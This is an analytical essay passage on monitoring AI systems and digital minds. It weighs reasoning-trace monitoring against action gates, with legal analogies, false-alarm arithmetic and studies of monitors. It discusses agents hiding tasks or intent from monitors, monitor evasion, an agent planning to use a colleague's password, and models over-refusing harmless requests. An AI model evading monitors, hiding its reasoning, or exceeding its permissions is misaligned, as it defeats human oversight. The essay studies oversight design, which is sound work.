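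False alarms can also do extreme harm if an overbroad rule permanently binds every future mind. A larger population alone doesn't change whether the check is worthwhile, since violations and false alarms grow together and *N* cancels out, but the rule could make the whole future worse. Let *W* be the value of the future under good rules. Suppose the check lowers the probability of losing all of it by *p*, while its overbreadth reduces the value of whatever future follows by a share *q*. If catastrophe is unlikely to begin with, the gain is roughly *pW* and the loss roughly *qW*. *W* cancels out, so the check is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *q*.

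If the check has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction but makes the future 0.1% worse, it does ten times as much harm as good, however valuable the future is. A loss of 0.1% seems possible under a permanent version of the thought rule, though this is a guess. A rule that expired each year unless legislators renewed it would carry much less of this risk, because they could fix the rule. Korbak and colleagues propose nothing permanent. In their post about the paper, they call monitoring a medium-term measure that might not scale to superintelligence.

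The inequality counts only violations that an action-level check would have missed. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning helped when the agent revealed a hidden task there but not in its tool calls. The reasoning may be the only clue in such cases, but *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. The strength of the argument from stakes therefore depends on which catastrophic violations can't be detected from any action until it is too late.

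### Who supports this for AI models, and for other minds

Developers already check the reasoning of AI models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning. Business Today reports that OpenAI monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding agent, Codex. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends developing standards for measuring how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, and using the results in deployment decisions.

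*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) has a more ambitious goal, which is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. To base one on monitoring reasoning, developers would need to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning and that this reasoning remains readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as central to the company's safety cases, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

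These proposals all concern today's AI models and their near successors, and none rests on a claim about moral status. OpenAI's remark about thought crimes comes closest to the language of freedom of thought, but the company uses it to explain why traces are informative and doesn't claim that models have a right to privacy. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector would search computers that may contain minds with moral status, but such a search is narrower than ongoing monitoring of everything those minds think.

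Extending the view to digital minds would also add a cost that the inequality leaves out. If a digital mind has a right not to reveal its thoughts, every reading infringes it, whether or not the monitor raises an alarm. In the example, there would be a billion intrusions a year in addition to a million false alarms. Even at $10 each, the intrusions would cost only $10 billion, far less than the $3 trillion gained by preventing three catastrophes. A defender of the right would therefore have to refuse to put a price on it.

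## The case for treating reasoning as evidence and only acts as violations

Under the third view, inspectors may read a computation's reasoning, but only an act can count as a violation. They can use the reasoning to interpret an act or decide whether to look more closely. Criminal law treats people in much the same way. Someone who takes another person's coat isn't a thief if she thought it was her own, and neither is someone who only thinks about stealing it.

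An American hate-crime case shows how a person's stated thoughts can serve as evidence. Todd Mitchell asked a group of young men whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people", and the group then attacked a 14-year-old white boy. Wisconsin law allowed a heavier penalty because of the racial motive. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously distinguished punishing the content of speech from using speech as evidence of motive. The Court also rejected the worry that people would suppress bigoted beliefs in case a prosecutor quoted them after some future crime, calling it "too speculative". That worry is less speculative for a digital mind if inspectors can look up everything it has ever thought.

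### How courts reach preparation without punishing thought

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as an act. Under Duff's definition, an agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that an act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that this definition doesn't require planning, so even a simple agent trained by reward might meet part of it. Such an agent may not meet the belief condition, because it has no model of what its actions could lead to. It also has no reasoning to read, so any evidence of intent would have to come from its conduct.

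An intention can be conditional. Mendlow describes a federal carjacking law that requires an intent to cause death or serious harm. A carjacker who hopes not to kill anyone, but would do so if the owner resisted, has the necessary intent, and an accomplice's testimony about the plan can prove it. Similarly, an AI agent's request for database access might look routine on its own, while its trace contains a plan to use a colleague's password if the gate blocks the request.

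The law of attempt covers people who haven't completed the crime. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute for American states, the defendant must have taken a "substantial step" towards it. According to Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, the step must be "strongly corroborative" of a criminal purpose. Examples include lying in wait, scouting the location, and possessing materials that can serve no lawful purpose for that person in the circumstances. The vaccine researcher has a lawful purpose for possessing listed biological material, while a novelist probably doesn't. An inspector could establish this from their jobs and licences without reading any thoughts, but the same check wouldn't distinguish a vaccine researcher who was plotting an attack from one who wasn't.

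The corroboration requirement is a compromise between two more extreme tests. In 1924, a New Zealand judge proposed that the act must be sufficient evidence of criminal intent on its own, but Mendlow reports that this test was widely rejected because almost no act passes it. At the other extreme, a "first act" test would allow conviction after any single step, and Duff warns that it would make prosecutors rely even more on confessions. Under the Code, a confession can help prove criminal purpose, but the conduct must also support that finding. The same requirement would protect an AI system with a misleading reasoning trace, because a frightening sentence in the trace couldn't establish an attempt if the system's conduct was consistent with its job.

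The Code also has a defence for people who abandon their plan completely and voluntarily, which preserves the incentive to change one's mind that Morris wanted to protect. The defence doesn't apply if they stopped because detection had become more likely, or if they were waiting for a better opportunity. Reading a digital mind's reasoning might help it here, because the trace could show whether it withdrew an order out of conscience or because it had noticed the gate.

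Conspiracy law can apply earlier, because the agreement itself can count as the act. *Criminal Conspiracy*, a paper from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers in the U.S., explains that an agreement was enough at common law, and that the general federal statute added an overt act, meaning that at least one conspirator must do something to further the plan. Many other federal conspiracy statutes don't require one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Conspiracy Law*. In a drug case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the law doesn't punish criminal thoughts but held that the agreement is the criminal act.

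Treating agreement alone as a crime would work badly for copies of a digital mind, because a message in which one copy accepts another's plan would already be a crime, even if the copies make up a single mind that is only thinking. Requiring an overt act mostly avoids this problem, because nothing counts as a violation until a copy acts outside the group.

### Where critics say the law stretches too far

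The drafters of the substantial-step test intended it to "broaden the scope of attempt liability", according to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a chapter from a criminal law treatise. Glanville Williams went further and described attempt law as punishing the intention, with the act needed only as evidence that the intention is firm. Mendlow thinks this gets the purpose of punishment wrong. In his example, someone tries to kill an enemy by sticking pins in a doll. A long prison sentence would punish the murderous wish, since the conduct is harmless. He argues that courts should match the sentence to the gravity of the conduct and consider the state of mind only as far as it makes the conduct worse.

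Terrorism and conspiracy laws attract similar complaints. An American court convicted Tarek Mehanna of offences related to supporting terrorism. Andrew March, an expert witness at the trial, later wrote that these were in essence thought crimes. Verdict's *How the Government May, and May Not, Punish People's Thoughts and Words* (2012) summarises March's objection that much of the conduct was innocent and became criminal only because it advocated ideas that supported al-Qaeda. Morrison's *The System of Modern Criminal Conspiracy* considers narrowing conspiracy law by redefining the overt act or requiring dangerousness.

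The UK Government has said it will legislate to criminalise planning a mass-casualty attack. British terrorism law already covers preparatory steps such as researching a target, but prosecutors must link them to an ideological cause, according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*. After a 17-year-old with no established ideological cause murdered three girls in Southport in 2024, the government asked its reviewer of terrorism legislation to examine the gap. Hall (2025), in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, advised against changing the definition of terrorism, which he considered wide enough already, and suggested a separate offence. Hello Rayo's *New offence over planning mass killings recommended following Southport murders* reports that the offence would apply to anyone who intends to kill two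 or more people and makes any preparation to do so, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

If "any preparation" is enough, buying a bus ticket could qualify, and the case would depend almost entirely on proof of intent. A similar rule for digital minds could treat the vaccine researcher's search for airport passenger numbers as preparation. Because that search is also a normal part of modelling an outbreak, inspectors would have little evidence of intent except the reasoning.

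### Five ways to combine the checks

Let *T*, the test in the thought rule, mean that some step in the reasoning describes a way to cause mass death. Let *A*, the test in the action rule, mean that the computation tries to send an unlicensed order for listed material. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ∧ means "and".

| Rule | Condition for a flag | Researcher's ordinary working day | Order sent the day after the licence lapsed | Plot before any order | Reasoning inspectors read |
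|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought alone | *T* | Flag | Flag | Flag | All |
| Act alone | *A* | No flag | Flag | No flag | None |
| Either | *T* ∨ *A* | Flag | Flag | Flag | All |
| Both | *T* ∧ *A* | No flag | Flag | No flag | All |
| Reasoning opened only after an act | *A*, then *T* | No flag | Flag | No flag | The reasoning behind the order |

Requiring both conditions gives the same verdicts as reading the reasoning only after an act, provided that the record contains the relevant steps. But the second approach leaves most reasoning unread.

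Neither rule helps the researcher whose licence lapsed yesterday. The researcher's reasoning describes outbreaks on every working day, so *T* is always true and adding it to *A* changes nothing. Inspectors instead need to check the reasoning for *P*, which means that the researcher knew the order was unlicensed and sent it anyway. The rule *A* ∧ *P* would clear a researcher who had missed the renewal date. Courts similarly ask about the purpose or knowledge behind a particular act. Determining whether *P* is true for one order is still hard, but it is much less work than classifying every thought.

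Using the reasoning to clear a suspect brings back the risk that a guilty agent will write an excuse. Inspectors can limit the damage by deciding separately what happens to the order and what happens to the researcher. The gate would block every unlicensed order, and the reasoning would affect only whether the researcher faced a penalty. A plotter with a convincing excuse would escape punishment but wouldn't get the material. The plotter could try again, so a trajectory rule should also count blocked orders.

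The third view can also let reasoning prompt an inquiry before any act. *T* ∨ *A* is then enough for a closer look, but a violation still requires *A*. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents is somewhat similar. IT Brief UK reports that it analyses both tool use and reasoning, then assigns each suspicious case a category and severity for human review. According to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in about five months and escalated roughly 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, to people. None reached the highest severity level. If each conversation corresponds to one session, people reviewed at most about one in 10,000 sessions, but the monitor processed all of them.

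### What should follow a flag

A flag can lead to anything from a line in a log to the deletion of the computation. One schedule that would fit the third view is this:

| Consequence | Effect on a digital mind | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Others may later learn what it thought or did | A flagged thought or act |
| Human review | A person sees some of its reasoning | A flag that automated checks can't explain |
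| Pause | It stops and can later resume from the same state | A blocked act, or strong evidence that a dangerous act is imminent |
| Penalty | It loses money, permissions or computing power | An act and evidence of its purpose |
| Deletion | It may die | A grave act, proof to the highest standard and a completed appeal |

The schedule extends the legal principle that heavier consequences need stronger evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while many civil claims need only be more likely true than false. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds this principle into a test for intent in an agent's recorded behaviour. The possible results are intentional, unintentional, or not enough evidence, and users can adjust the thresholds to suit different standards of proof.

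Some consequences would also differ in severity for a digital mind. A pause could be gentler than detaining a human, because a stopped mind needn't experience the wait, although it would miss what happened meanwhile. Deletion could be the harshest penalty, but a court could keep a stored copy until the appeal ended. If the appeal succeeded, the mind could be restored, and the deletion would have amounted to a long pause.

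Suppose the government kept the overbroad thought rule but only logged each flag. Duff's work offers some support for a mild response to mere intentions. He says that warning someone to abandon a plan treats him as a person who can still respond to reasons, while convicting him at that stage treats him as someone who won't be dissuaded. A question from a reviewer would be closer to a warning, and a single log entry would do the vaccine researcher almost no harm.

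The burden adds up, however. If the thought rule flagged the researcher twenty times a day, it would create 5,000 log entries in a year of 250 working days. A reviewer who later investigated the lapsed licence would find thousands of entries about mass death that reflected only the researcher's job. A colleague who made the same paperwork mistake while studying hay fever would have no such entries. If each flag caused a ten-minute pause instead of a log entry, the researcher would lose more than three hours a day.

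A light consequence can gradually become a heavy one without anybody finding a violation. To prevent this, legislators could make log entries expire, forbid anyone from treating the number of entries as evidence of guilt, and require an act before any penalty. With those limits, an overbroad trigger might be acceptable for deciding where reviewers should look.

### Reading too much or acting too late

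A defender of private thought can object that the third view still lets inspectors read minds. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart warned that searching for people with unexecuted criminal intentions would involve "vast incursions into individual privacy and liberty". Mendlow replies that the state could punish only the rare intentions that are dangerous, depraved and provable. That would mean fewer punishments, but inspectors might still have to search just as many minds to find those intentions.

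Much of this objection is met if the reasoning is opened only after an act, but somebody still has to record everyone's reasoning in advance. A later government could search the archive under a different rule. Encrypted storage and early erasure would reduce this risk. The researcher with the lapsed licence would still have its private reasoning read because of a paperwork mistake.

The same critic can question whether inspectors need the reasoning at all, since courts often infer intent from patterns of conduct. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes doing this for AI systems by examining the goals their developers gave them. For example, a reward function designed to evade copyright protections would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe, which a court could trace back to the developer. This method suits a system that somebody built for a bad purpose, but it would reveal less about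 a digital mind that formed a bad purpose on its own.

Supporters of checking reasoning worry that waiting for an act could be fatal if the first act leaves no chance to intervene. Attempt law assumes that the police have time to intervene between a substantial step and the finished crime. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two legal scholars whom Mendlow discusses, argue that a person isn't culpable until she unleashes a risk she no longer fully controls. On their view, a digital mind that could start a catastrophe with one irrevocable message would become culpable only when nobody could stop the catastrophe, and a penalty would then be pointless.

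Legislators could move the threshold earlier, as Britain plans to do. But earlier acts look more like ordinary work, so judging them depends more on the reasoning behind them. A rule that a single search query can break mostly punishes the thought behind the query. An action gate is better where it works, because it can block even a first act. It could stop the unlicensed order, but it might let through a vaccine design with a hidden flaw. Inspectors who read reasoning only after an act is flagged would then never see the reasoning that explained the flaw.

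## How many false alarms the choice removes

The vaccine researcher breaks the thought rule every working day but the action rule only when a licence lapses. Most computations have nothing to do with disease, though, so this example doesn't show which rule flags fewer innocent computations overall. That depends on how often innocent reasoning contains a thought that looks forbidden and how often an action check blocks something harmless.

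Suppose an action check and a thought rule are each applied to one million computations, ten of which involve real violations. The action check makes one decision per computation and is as accurate as Claude Code's gate, with a false positive rate of 0.4% and a true positive rate of 83%. The thought rule has a perfect detector.

| Check | Innocent computations flagged | Violations caught | Alarms that are real |
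|---|---|---|---|
| Action check | 4,000 | 8.3 | 1 in 480 |
| Thought rule, if 2% of innocent computations contain a matching thought | 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Thought rule, if 0.1% do | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

If 2% of innocent computations contain a matching thought, choosing the action check removes about 16,000 false alarms, but if only 0.1% do, it adds 3,000. The two rules flag the same number of innocent computations when the share is 0.4%.

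Both shares are assumptions, and the true share is the most important missing measurement. The share would be about 2% if one computation in fifty worked on epidemics, security or crime fiction and nearly all of those described a way to kill many people at some point. A share of 0.1% would fit a society where most computations balance accounts and route parcels. Developers could estimate the share for current AI models by running a classifier over stored reasoning traces from ordinary work and having people check a sample of the flags. That estimate might not apply to digital minds, which could think about much more than their jobs.

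Two assumptions in the table favor the thought rule: every violator has a matching thought that the detector can read, and the detector never errs. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the computations without a matching thought, false alarms would rise from 1,000 to about 11,000. The thought rule would produce fewer false alarms than the action check's 4,000 only if that error rate were below 0.3%.

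### Many actions, and many more thoughts

The table is generous to the action check too. The 0.4% is a rate per tool call, meaning a single command or request, and an agent can make hundreds of them in a session. If errors on different calls were independent, the share of innocent sessions with at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.004)^*k*,

where *k* is the number of calls the gate checks. That is 3.9% for ten calls, 18% for fifty and 33% for a hundred. With fifty checked calls each, the action check would flag about 180,000 of the million innocent computations at least once. Real errors probably cluster, because an agent often repeats the kind of command that the classifier dislikes, so the true share should be lower.

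Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll software company Gusto, include a denial. The formula gives 10% for a session with about 26 checked calls. Some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct, so fewer than 10% of its sessions should include a false alarm.

A thought rule has the same problem on a larger scale, because a computation usually has many more reasoning steps than actions. If a detector checks 1,000 steps and wrongly flags 0.4% of the innocent ones, again independently, it will flag about 98% of innocent computations. To wrongly flag only 0.4% of innocent computations, it could wrongly flag only about four steps in a million. A detector that judged the whole trace at once would avoid this multiplication, but it would have to find a few incriminating lines in a very long text.

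False alarms also disrupt fairly little when the check applies to actions. Anthropic explains that the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer approach, so a false positive usually leads to just one retry. If a check on reasoning forbids a thought that a researcher's work requires, the researcher has no other approach to try.

### How firm the gate's figures are

The 0.4% is 40 wrongly blocked calls out of 10,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate for this kind of traffic could plausibly be between 0.3% and 0.5%, or 2,900 to 5,400 false alarms in a million calls. The miss rate is much less certain. With about nine misses in 52 cases, it could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

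The way Anthropic collected the 52 cases may also make the gate look better than it is. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overstepping that nobody noticed. The gate missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, but real attempts may be less blatant.

The false positive rate could also be too low. Some harmless calls, such as reading a file or editing code inside the project, skip the classifier entirely. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls include these. If they do, the rate is higher among the calls the classifier judges. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. Its August 2026 results include new miss rates but no new false positive rate.

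Two of the company's design experiments suggest how to make an action check more accurate without reading the agent's reasoning. In the first, Anthropic's engineers showed the classifier only the agent's tool calls. This version had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, so the engineers put the users' messages back. Whatever the agent was thinking, a user's request shows whether a command is authorised, just as the licence register shows whether the vaccine researcher's order is authorised.

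The second experiment came after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

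### Requiring two signals

A government could cut false alarms sharply by flagging a computation only if its actions and its reasoning both look bad, but it would then miss any violation that either check misses. Let *f*ₐ and *f*ₜ be the false positive rates of the action check and the thought check, and suppose their errors are independent. The combined false positive rate is *f*ₐ*f*ₜ if the rule requires both signals, and *f*ₐ + *f*ₜ − *f*ₐ*f*ₜ if either is enough. The same formulas apply to the true positive rates.

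The next table uses the gate's rates for actions. For thoughts, it assumes that the detector flags 2% of innocent computations and 90% of violators, since some violators will hide the thought.

| Condition for a flag | Innocent computations flagged | Violations caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Action alone | 4,000 | 8.3 |
| Thought alone | 20,000 | 9.0 |
| Either | 23,920 | 9.8 |
| Both | 80 | 7.5 |

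Requiring both signals removes 98% of the action check's false alarms, leaving 80, and loses a tenth of the violations it would have caught. The figure of 80 depends on the two kinds of false alarm being unrelated. If all 4,000 innocent computations were like the vaccine researcher's, whose reasoning matches every day, requiring both signals would remove none of the false alarms.

The two stages of Anthropic's gate show the same tradeoff on real data. The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. Both stages read the same input, so these figures don't show what reading the agent's reasoning would add.

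With a different pair of checks, requiring both to object would have missed most of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's comparison of the gate with 1,053 paid testers, the gate blocked 800 dangerous commands that the tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the gate allowed. It follows that both blocked 137. Requiring both to object would therefore have stopped 13% of the dangerous commands, whereas letting either one block would have stopped 90%.

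The testers weren't reading the agent's reasoning, but the same arithmetic applies to any weak second signal. A rule that flags an action only when both checks do can't catch more violations than the weaker check catches alone. If the most dangerous systems can keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning traces, a rule that also requires evidence from the trace will miss the cases that matter most.

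Anthropic's engineers consider action blocking and reasoning monitors complementary, because a model that hides its reasoning may still trigger a rule about actions, and a model whose actions look harmless may reveal its intent in its reasoning. That supports the opposite combination, in which either signal can raise an alarm, but it brings back all 20,000 false alarms from the reasoning monitor.

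### Action rules can be too broad as well

A rule about actions can still be broad. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested rules that check whether an agent's planned action is still safe when it takes effect, in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. For example, an agent might read that a copy of a dataset has passed validation and decide to put it into use. Somebody else may change the record while the agent is planning. The agent should stop if the change is a failed validation, but it can go ahead if the change is a routine audit note.

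The researchers compared three rules on sixteen types of operation in a working database. The broad rule blocked an action if anything in the system had changed, the narrower rule blocked it if the record involved had changed, and the precise rule blocked it only if the facts that made the action safe no longer held. In the situations that the precise rule was written for, all three prevented every unsafe change. On 1,600 harmless changes, the broad rule blocked 100% of the actions, the narrower rule 80% and the precise rule none.

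These false alarms come almost entirely from the rule being too broad, because a database can detect without error whether a record has changed. Change is a poor proxy for danger, just as a description of mass death is a poor proxy for a plan to cause it. The 80% figure reflects the experiment's design, in which four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record itself.

In a second test, how often the middle rule wrongly blocked attempts depended heavily on what other users were doing, even though the rule and its detector stayed the same. With sixteen other users changing records, it wrongly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of those users' changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. A thought rule would behave similarly. It would flag few innocent computations in a society of accountants and very many in one that had just assigned half its digital minds to work on a pandemic.

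The researchers also tested the rules on five dangers that the precise rule's conditions didn't mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The precise rule missed all five, while the two broader rules stopped three. A supporter of the thought rule could likewise argue that a broad rule sometimes catches a danger nobody thought to list. But in the main experiment, the broadest rule let only 29% of all operations finish safely, compared with 74% for the precise rule.

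Rules about whole sequences of actions can also be broad. Kekatos and others (2026), cited by Zheng and colleagues, replayed recorded agent runs through formal monitors, programs that check a sequence of events against rules written in logic. The monitors caught most attacks, but the generic rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, a trajectory rule would flag 293,000 of the million innocent computations, almost fifteen times as many as the thought rule at 2%.

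Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied monitors that judge the record of an agent's actions and what its tools returned. Across four combinations of monitor and test set, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were raised on safe runs, for a total of 239 false alarms out of 510. The researchers attribute these to both low alarm thresholds and criteria that include borderline behaviour, so the figures reflect overly broad criteria as well as detector error.

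These percentages are shares of alarms, so they can't be compared directly with the gate's 0.4%, which is a share of innocent cases. If about one command in 180 were a real violation, 47% of the gate's alarms would also be false. If there were only ten violations in a million computations, more than 99.7% of its alarms would be false. A test set with many violations therefore makes a monitor's alarms look much more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

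The monitors' scores did not help reviewers find the false alarms. When Yan and colleagues used the scores to sort the alarms from least to most suspicious, 12 of the first 27 were false, about as many as a random order would give. They then trained a separate program using forty runs per combination that people had verified as safe. When this program sorted the alarms, nearly 23 of the first 27 were false on average.

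That would let reviewers clear many innocent agents quickly, and the program needed no extra access to the agents' reasoning. But about four of the 27 alarms were genuine, so automatically dismissing everything near the front of the queue would release real violators. Yan and colleagues keep every alarm and change only the order in which reviewers check them.

### What a look at the reasoning changes

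A monitor that does better when it can see the reasoning may be missing less or raising fewer false alarms, and many comparisons don't separate the two. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines two small models that pass their data through the same layers several times before writing each piece of text. Monitors that saw only the models' actions scored much lower than monitors that saw the reasoning or all the messages. The comparison gives only one score per task, so we can't tell whether the difference came from misses or false alarms.

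The results also varied by task and model. On a test of legal judgements, action-only monitoring of the smaller model scored 93% when the model ran its layers four times and 32% when it ran them eight times. For the larger model, the score stayed above 95% at every setting.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), a study of self-driving cars, counts the two kinds of error separately. It uses an NVIDIA model that writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre, such as changing lanes to get past slower traffic, and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The study's monitors raise an alarm if the planned path doesn't carry out the manoeuvre in the text. In most of them, an AI judge compares the two. The researchers tried four judges, with and without map data showing where the lanes run. They used 100 plans with sound written reasoning, of which people had labelled nine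 unsafe and 91 safe.

| Monitor | Reads the reasoning? | Unsafe plans flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge with lane data | Yes | 7 | 18 to 38 |
| AI judge without lane data | Yes | 5 to 6 | 28 to 44 |
| Matching of set phrases | Yes | 2 | 20 |
| Distance to other road users | No | 4 | 33 |
| Unusual camera images, two versions | No | 0 to 3 | 3 to 16 |

The AI judges caught more unsafe plans than any monitor that ignored the reasoning. They also raised many false alarms, but not always more than the other monitors did. The best judge caught three more unsafe plans than the distance monitor and raised 18 false alarms, compared with the distance monitor's 33. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the judges flagged seven to ten, while the monitors that ignored the reasoning flagged one to four.

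The comparison includes only nine unsafe plans, and it isn't quite fair because neither monitor that ignores the reasoning looks at the planned path. Until somebody tests a judge that receives the path and the lane data without the written reason, the advantage could come partly from the path. The lane data, which describe the action's surroundings and not the model's thoughts, cut the best judge's false alarms from 28 to 18. Claude Code's gate benefits similarly from the user's messages.

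Most of the false alarms come from the rule of flagging any mismatch between the reasoning and the path, because a car that departs from its written reasoning is often still driving safely. Human labelers found a mismatch in seven of the nine unsafe plans, but also in 19 of the 91 safe ones, which gives the rule an overbreadth of about 21%. A detector that found every mismatch and nothing else would raise 19 false alarms, one more than the best judge did.

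The setting also made the task easier than it would be on the road. Yu and colleagues began with 150 plans, then identified by hand the 50 with unsound reasoning and set them aside. Most of those 50 cited something that the cameras didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane, and eight of the 17 unsafe plans were among them. On the road, a monitor would have to recognise unsound reasoning by itself.

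### Whether forbidden-looking thoughts are harmless

The case against the thought rule depends on most matching thoughts leading to nothing bad. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), a study of safety-trained models' tendency to refuse harmless requests, gives some reason to doubt this. Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful requests to four openly available reasoning models, and an automated classifier scored the reasoning and final answers for harmfulness. When the reasoning was more harmful, the answer tended to be less safe, and the models seldom reasoned harmfully and then gave a safe answer.

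Every request in the test was harmful, so the result is little evidence of whether this pattern would hold for a vaccine researcher who receives legitimate ones. If it held generally, a forbidden-looking thought would be a useful warning. The request itself may also explain the pattern, since a cleverly worded one could make both the reasoning and the answer worse. In that case, the thought would still be evidence of a bad answer, but suppressing the thought might not prevent that answer.

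The study also offers weak evidence about the missing share. Even on harmful requests, most of the reasoning fell into the least harmful of five categories. The models probably write harmful reasoning even less often in ordinary work, which would favour 0.1% over 2%. The evidence is weak because these are small models with safety training, and because the classifier measured harmful content in general, not descriptions of mass death. A digital mind without such training might think about dangerous subjects as freely as people do.

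Kim and Kumar think the models' caution is part of the problem, because a model that avoids every unsafe interpretation of an ambiguous request may refuse even when a safe and helpful answer exists. They therefore trained a model to explore harmful reasoning and then answer safely. On harmful requests, they gave it one reward for the harmfulness of its reasoning, up to a cap, and another for the safety of its answer.

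The researchers first added the two rewards together and applied the sum to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, which also made answers to harmless requests less helpful. They then rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. They report that the resulting model balances safety and refusals better than other open models of its size and type, and that it resists attacks that plant harmful text at the start of its reasoning.

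In one example, a user asks for help with blackmail. The trained model reasons through how to obtain compromising images and what to do with them, then decides to stop and refuses. A version of the thought rule for blackmail would flag this computation, but a check on outputs would not. The model would break the thought rule most often on the requests it had learned to handle well.

So how well a harmful thought predicts a harmful answer can depend on how developers trained the model. Anyone who uses thoughts as evidence would need to measure this again for each new model. A rule about thoughts would also change the models themselves. If developers trained models to avoid forbidden-looking thoughts, the models would refuse more innocent requests, according to Kim and Kumar's account. Those refusals are also false alarms, but a count of flagged computations wouldn't include them.

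### A thought as the offence or as evidence

If the thought itself is the offence, the 20,000 innocent thinkers in the example are all offenders, and no investigation can clear them.

If the thought is only evidence about an act, inspectors start from the action check's 4,008 alarms and don't read the other 996,000 traces. The number of false alarms they can then remove depends on how many of the innocent computations *with flagged acts* contain a matching thought. If only 2% do, reading the reasoning leaves 80 false alarms and 7.5 real violations, so about one remaining alarm in twelve is real. If 90% do, because nearly everyone who orders biological material thinks about disease, then innocent and guilty computations match equally often, and reading the traces would not help inspectors distinguish them.

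The inspectors should learn more by asking whether the researcher knew that this order was unlicensed. Suppose they would wrongly judge 5% of innocent researchers to have known, and would recognise 90% of the guilty ones. The 4,000 false alarms would fall to 200, and about one in 28 of the remaining alarms would be real.

Those rates are invented, and the driving study suggests that real ones could be much worse. It too compared reasoning with a particular act, and human labelers found a mismatch only 3.7 times as often in unsafe plans as in safe ones. Evidence of that strength would raise the share of real violations among the action check's alarms from one in 480 to about one in 130. A reviewer could use it to decide which alarms to open first, but it would be far too weak to justify a penalty.

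## Which rules can be enforced from outside a computation

A better detector or a narrower rule can reduce false alarms, but some rules can't be enforced by checking actions. For some of these rules, there is never a point at which one can tell that a violation has happened. For others, computations that break the rule act exactly like those that follow it.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting a program

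An action trace is the sequence of actions that a computation sends across its boundary. The vaccine researcher's might begin with a search, a message to a colleague and an order to a supplier. A rule about action traces is a *safety property* if every violation becomes definite at some finite point and nothing that happens later can undo it. More exactly, let *P* be the set of traces that obey the rule. For every trace *s* outside *P*, there must be a step *i* such that

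*s*₁*s*₂…*s*ᵢ*t* ∉ *P* for every continuation *t*.

The action rule is a safety property because the first unlicensed order for listed material breaks it, and nothing the researcher does afterwards can undo that. A rule that the researcher must eventually destroy every sample it orders is not a safety property. A researcher that still has a sample after a year could destroy it the next day, so no finite record can show that it broke the rule.

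Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only rules that are safety properties. A monitor receives only the run in progress, so the rule has to apply to each run by itself. It can't predict later steps, so it has to halt a run that has broken the rule so far, even if a later step might have repaired the damage. It also has to detect a violation after a finite number of steps, or it would never halt the run.

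Rules about the flow of information can't be enforced from outside, because whether one run breaks them depends on what would happen in other runs. Suppose the researcher must not let a patient's confidential record influence a published vaccine design. Whether the record influenced the design depends on what the researcher would have published if the record had been different, but a run contains only one record and one design.

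A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This would keep the patient's record out of the researcher's messages, but it would also block a report that had nothing to do with the record. Replacing a rule that no monitor can enforce with one that a monitor can enforce may therefore forbid harmless runs too, and in the extreme case the new rule prevents every violation by forbidding every run.

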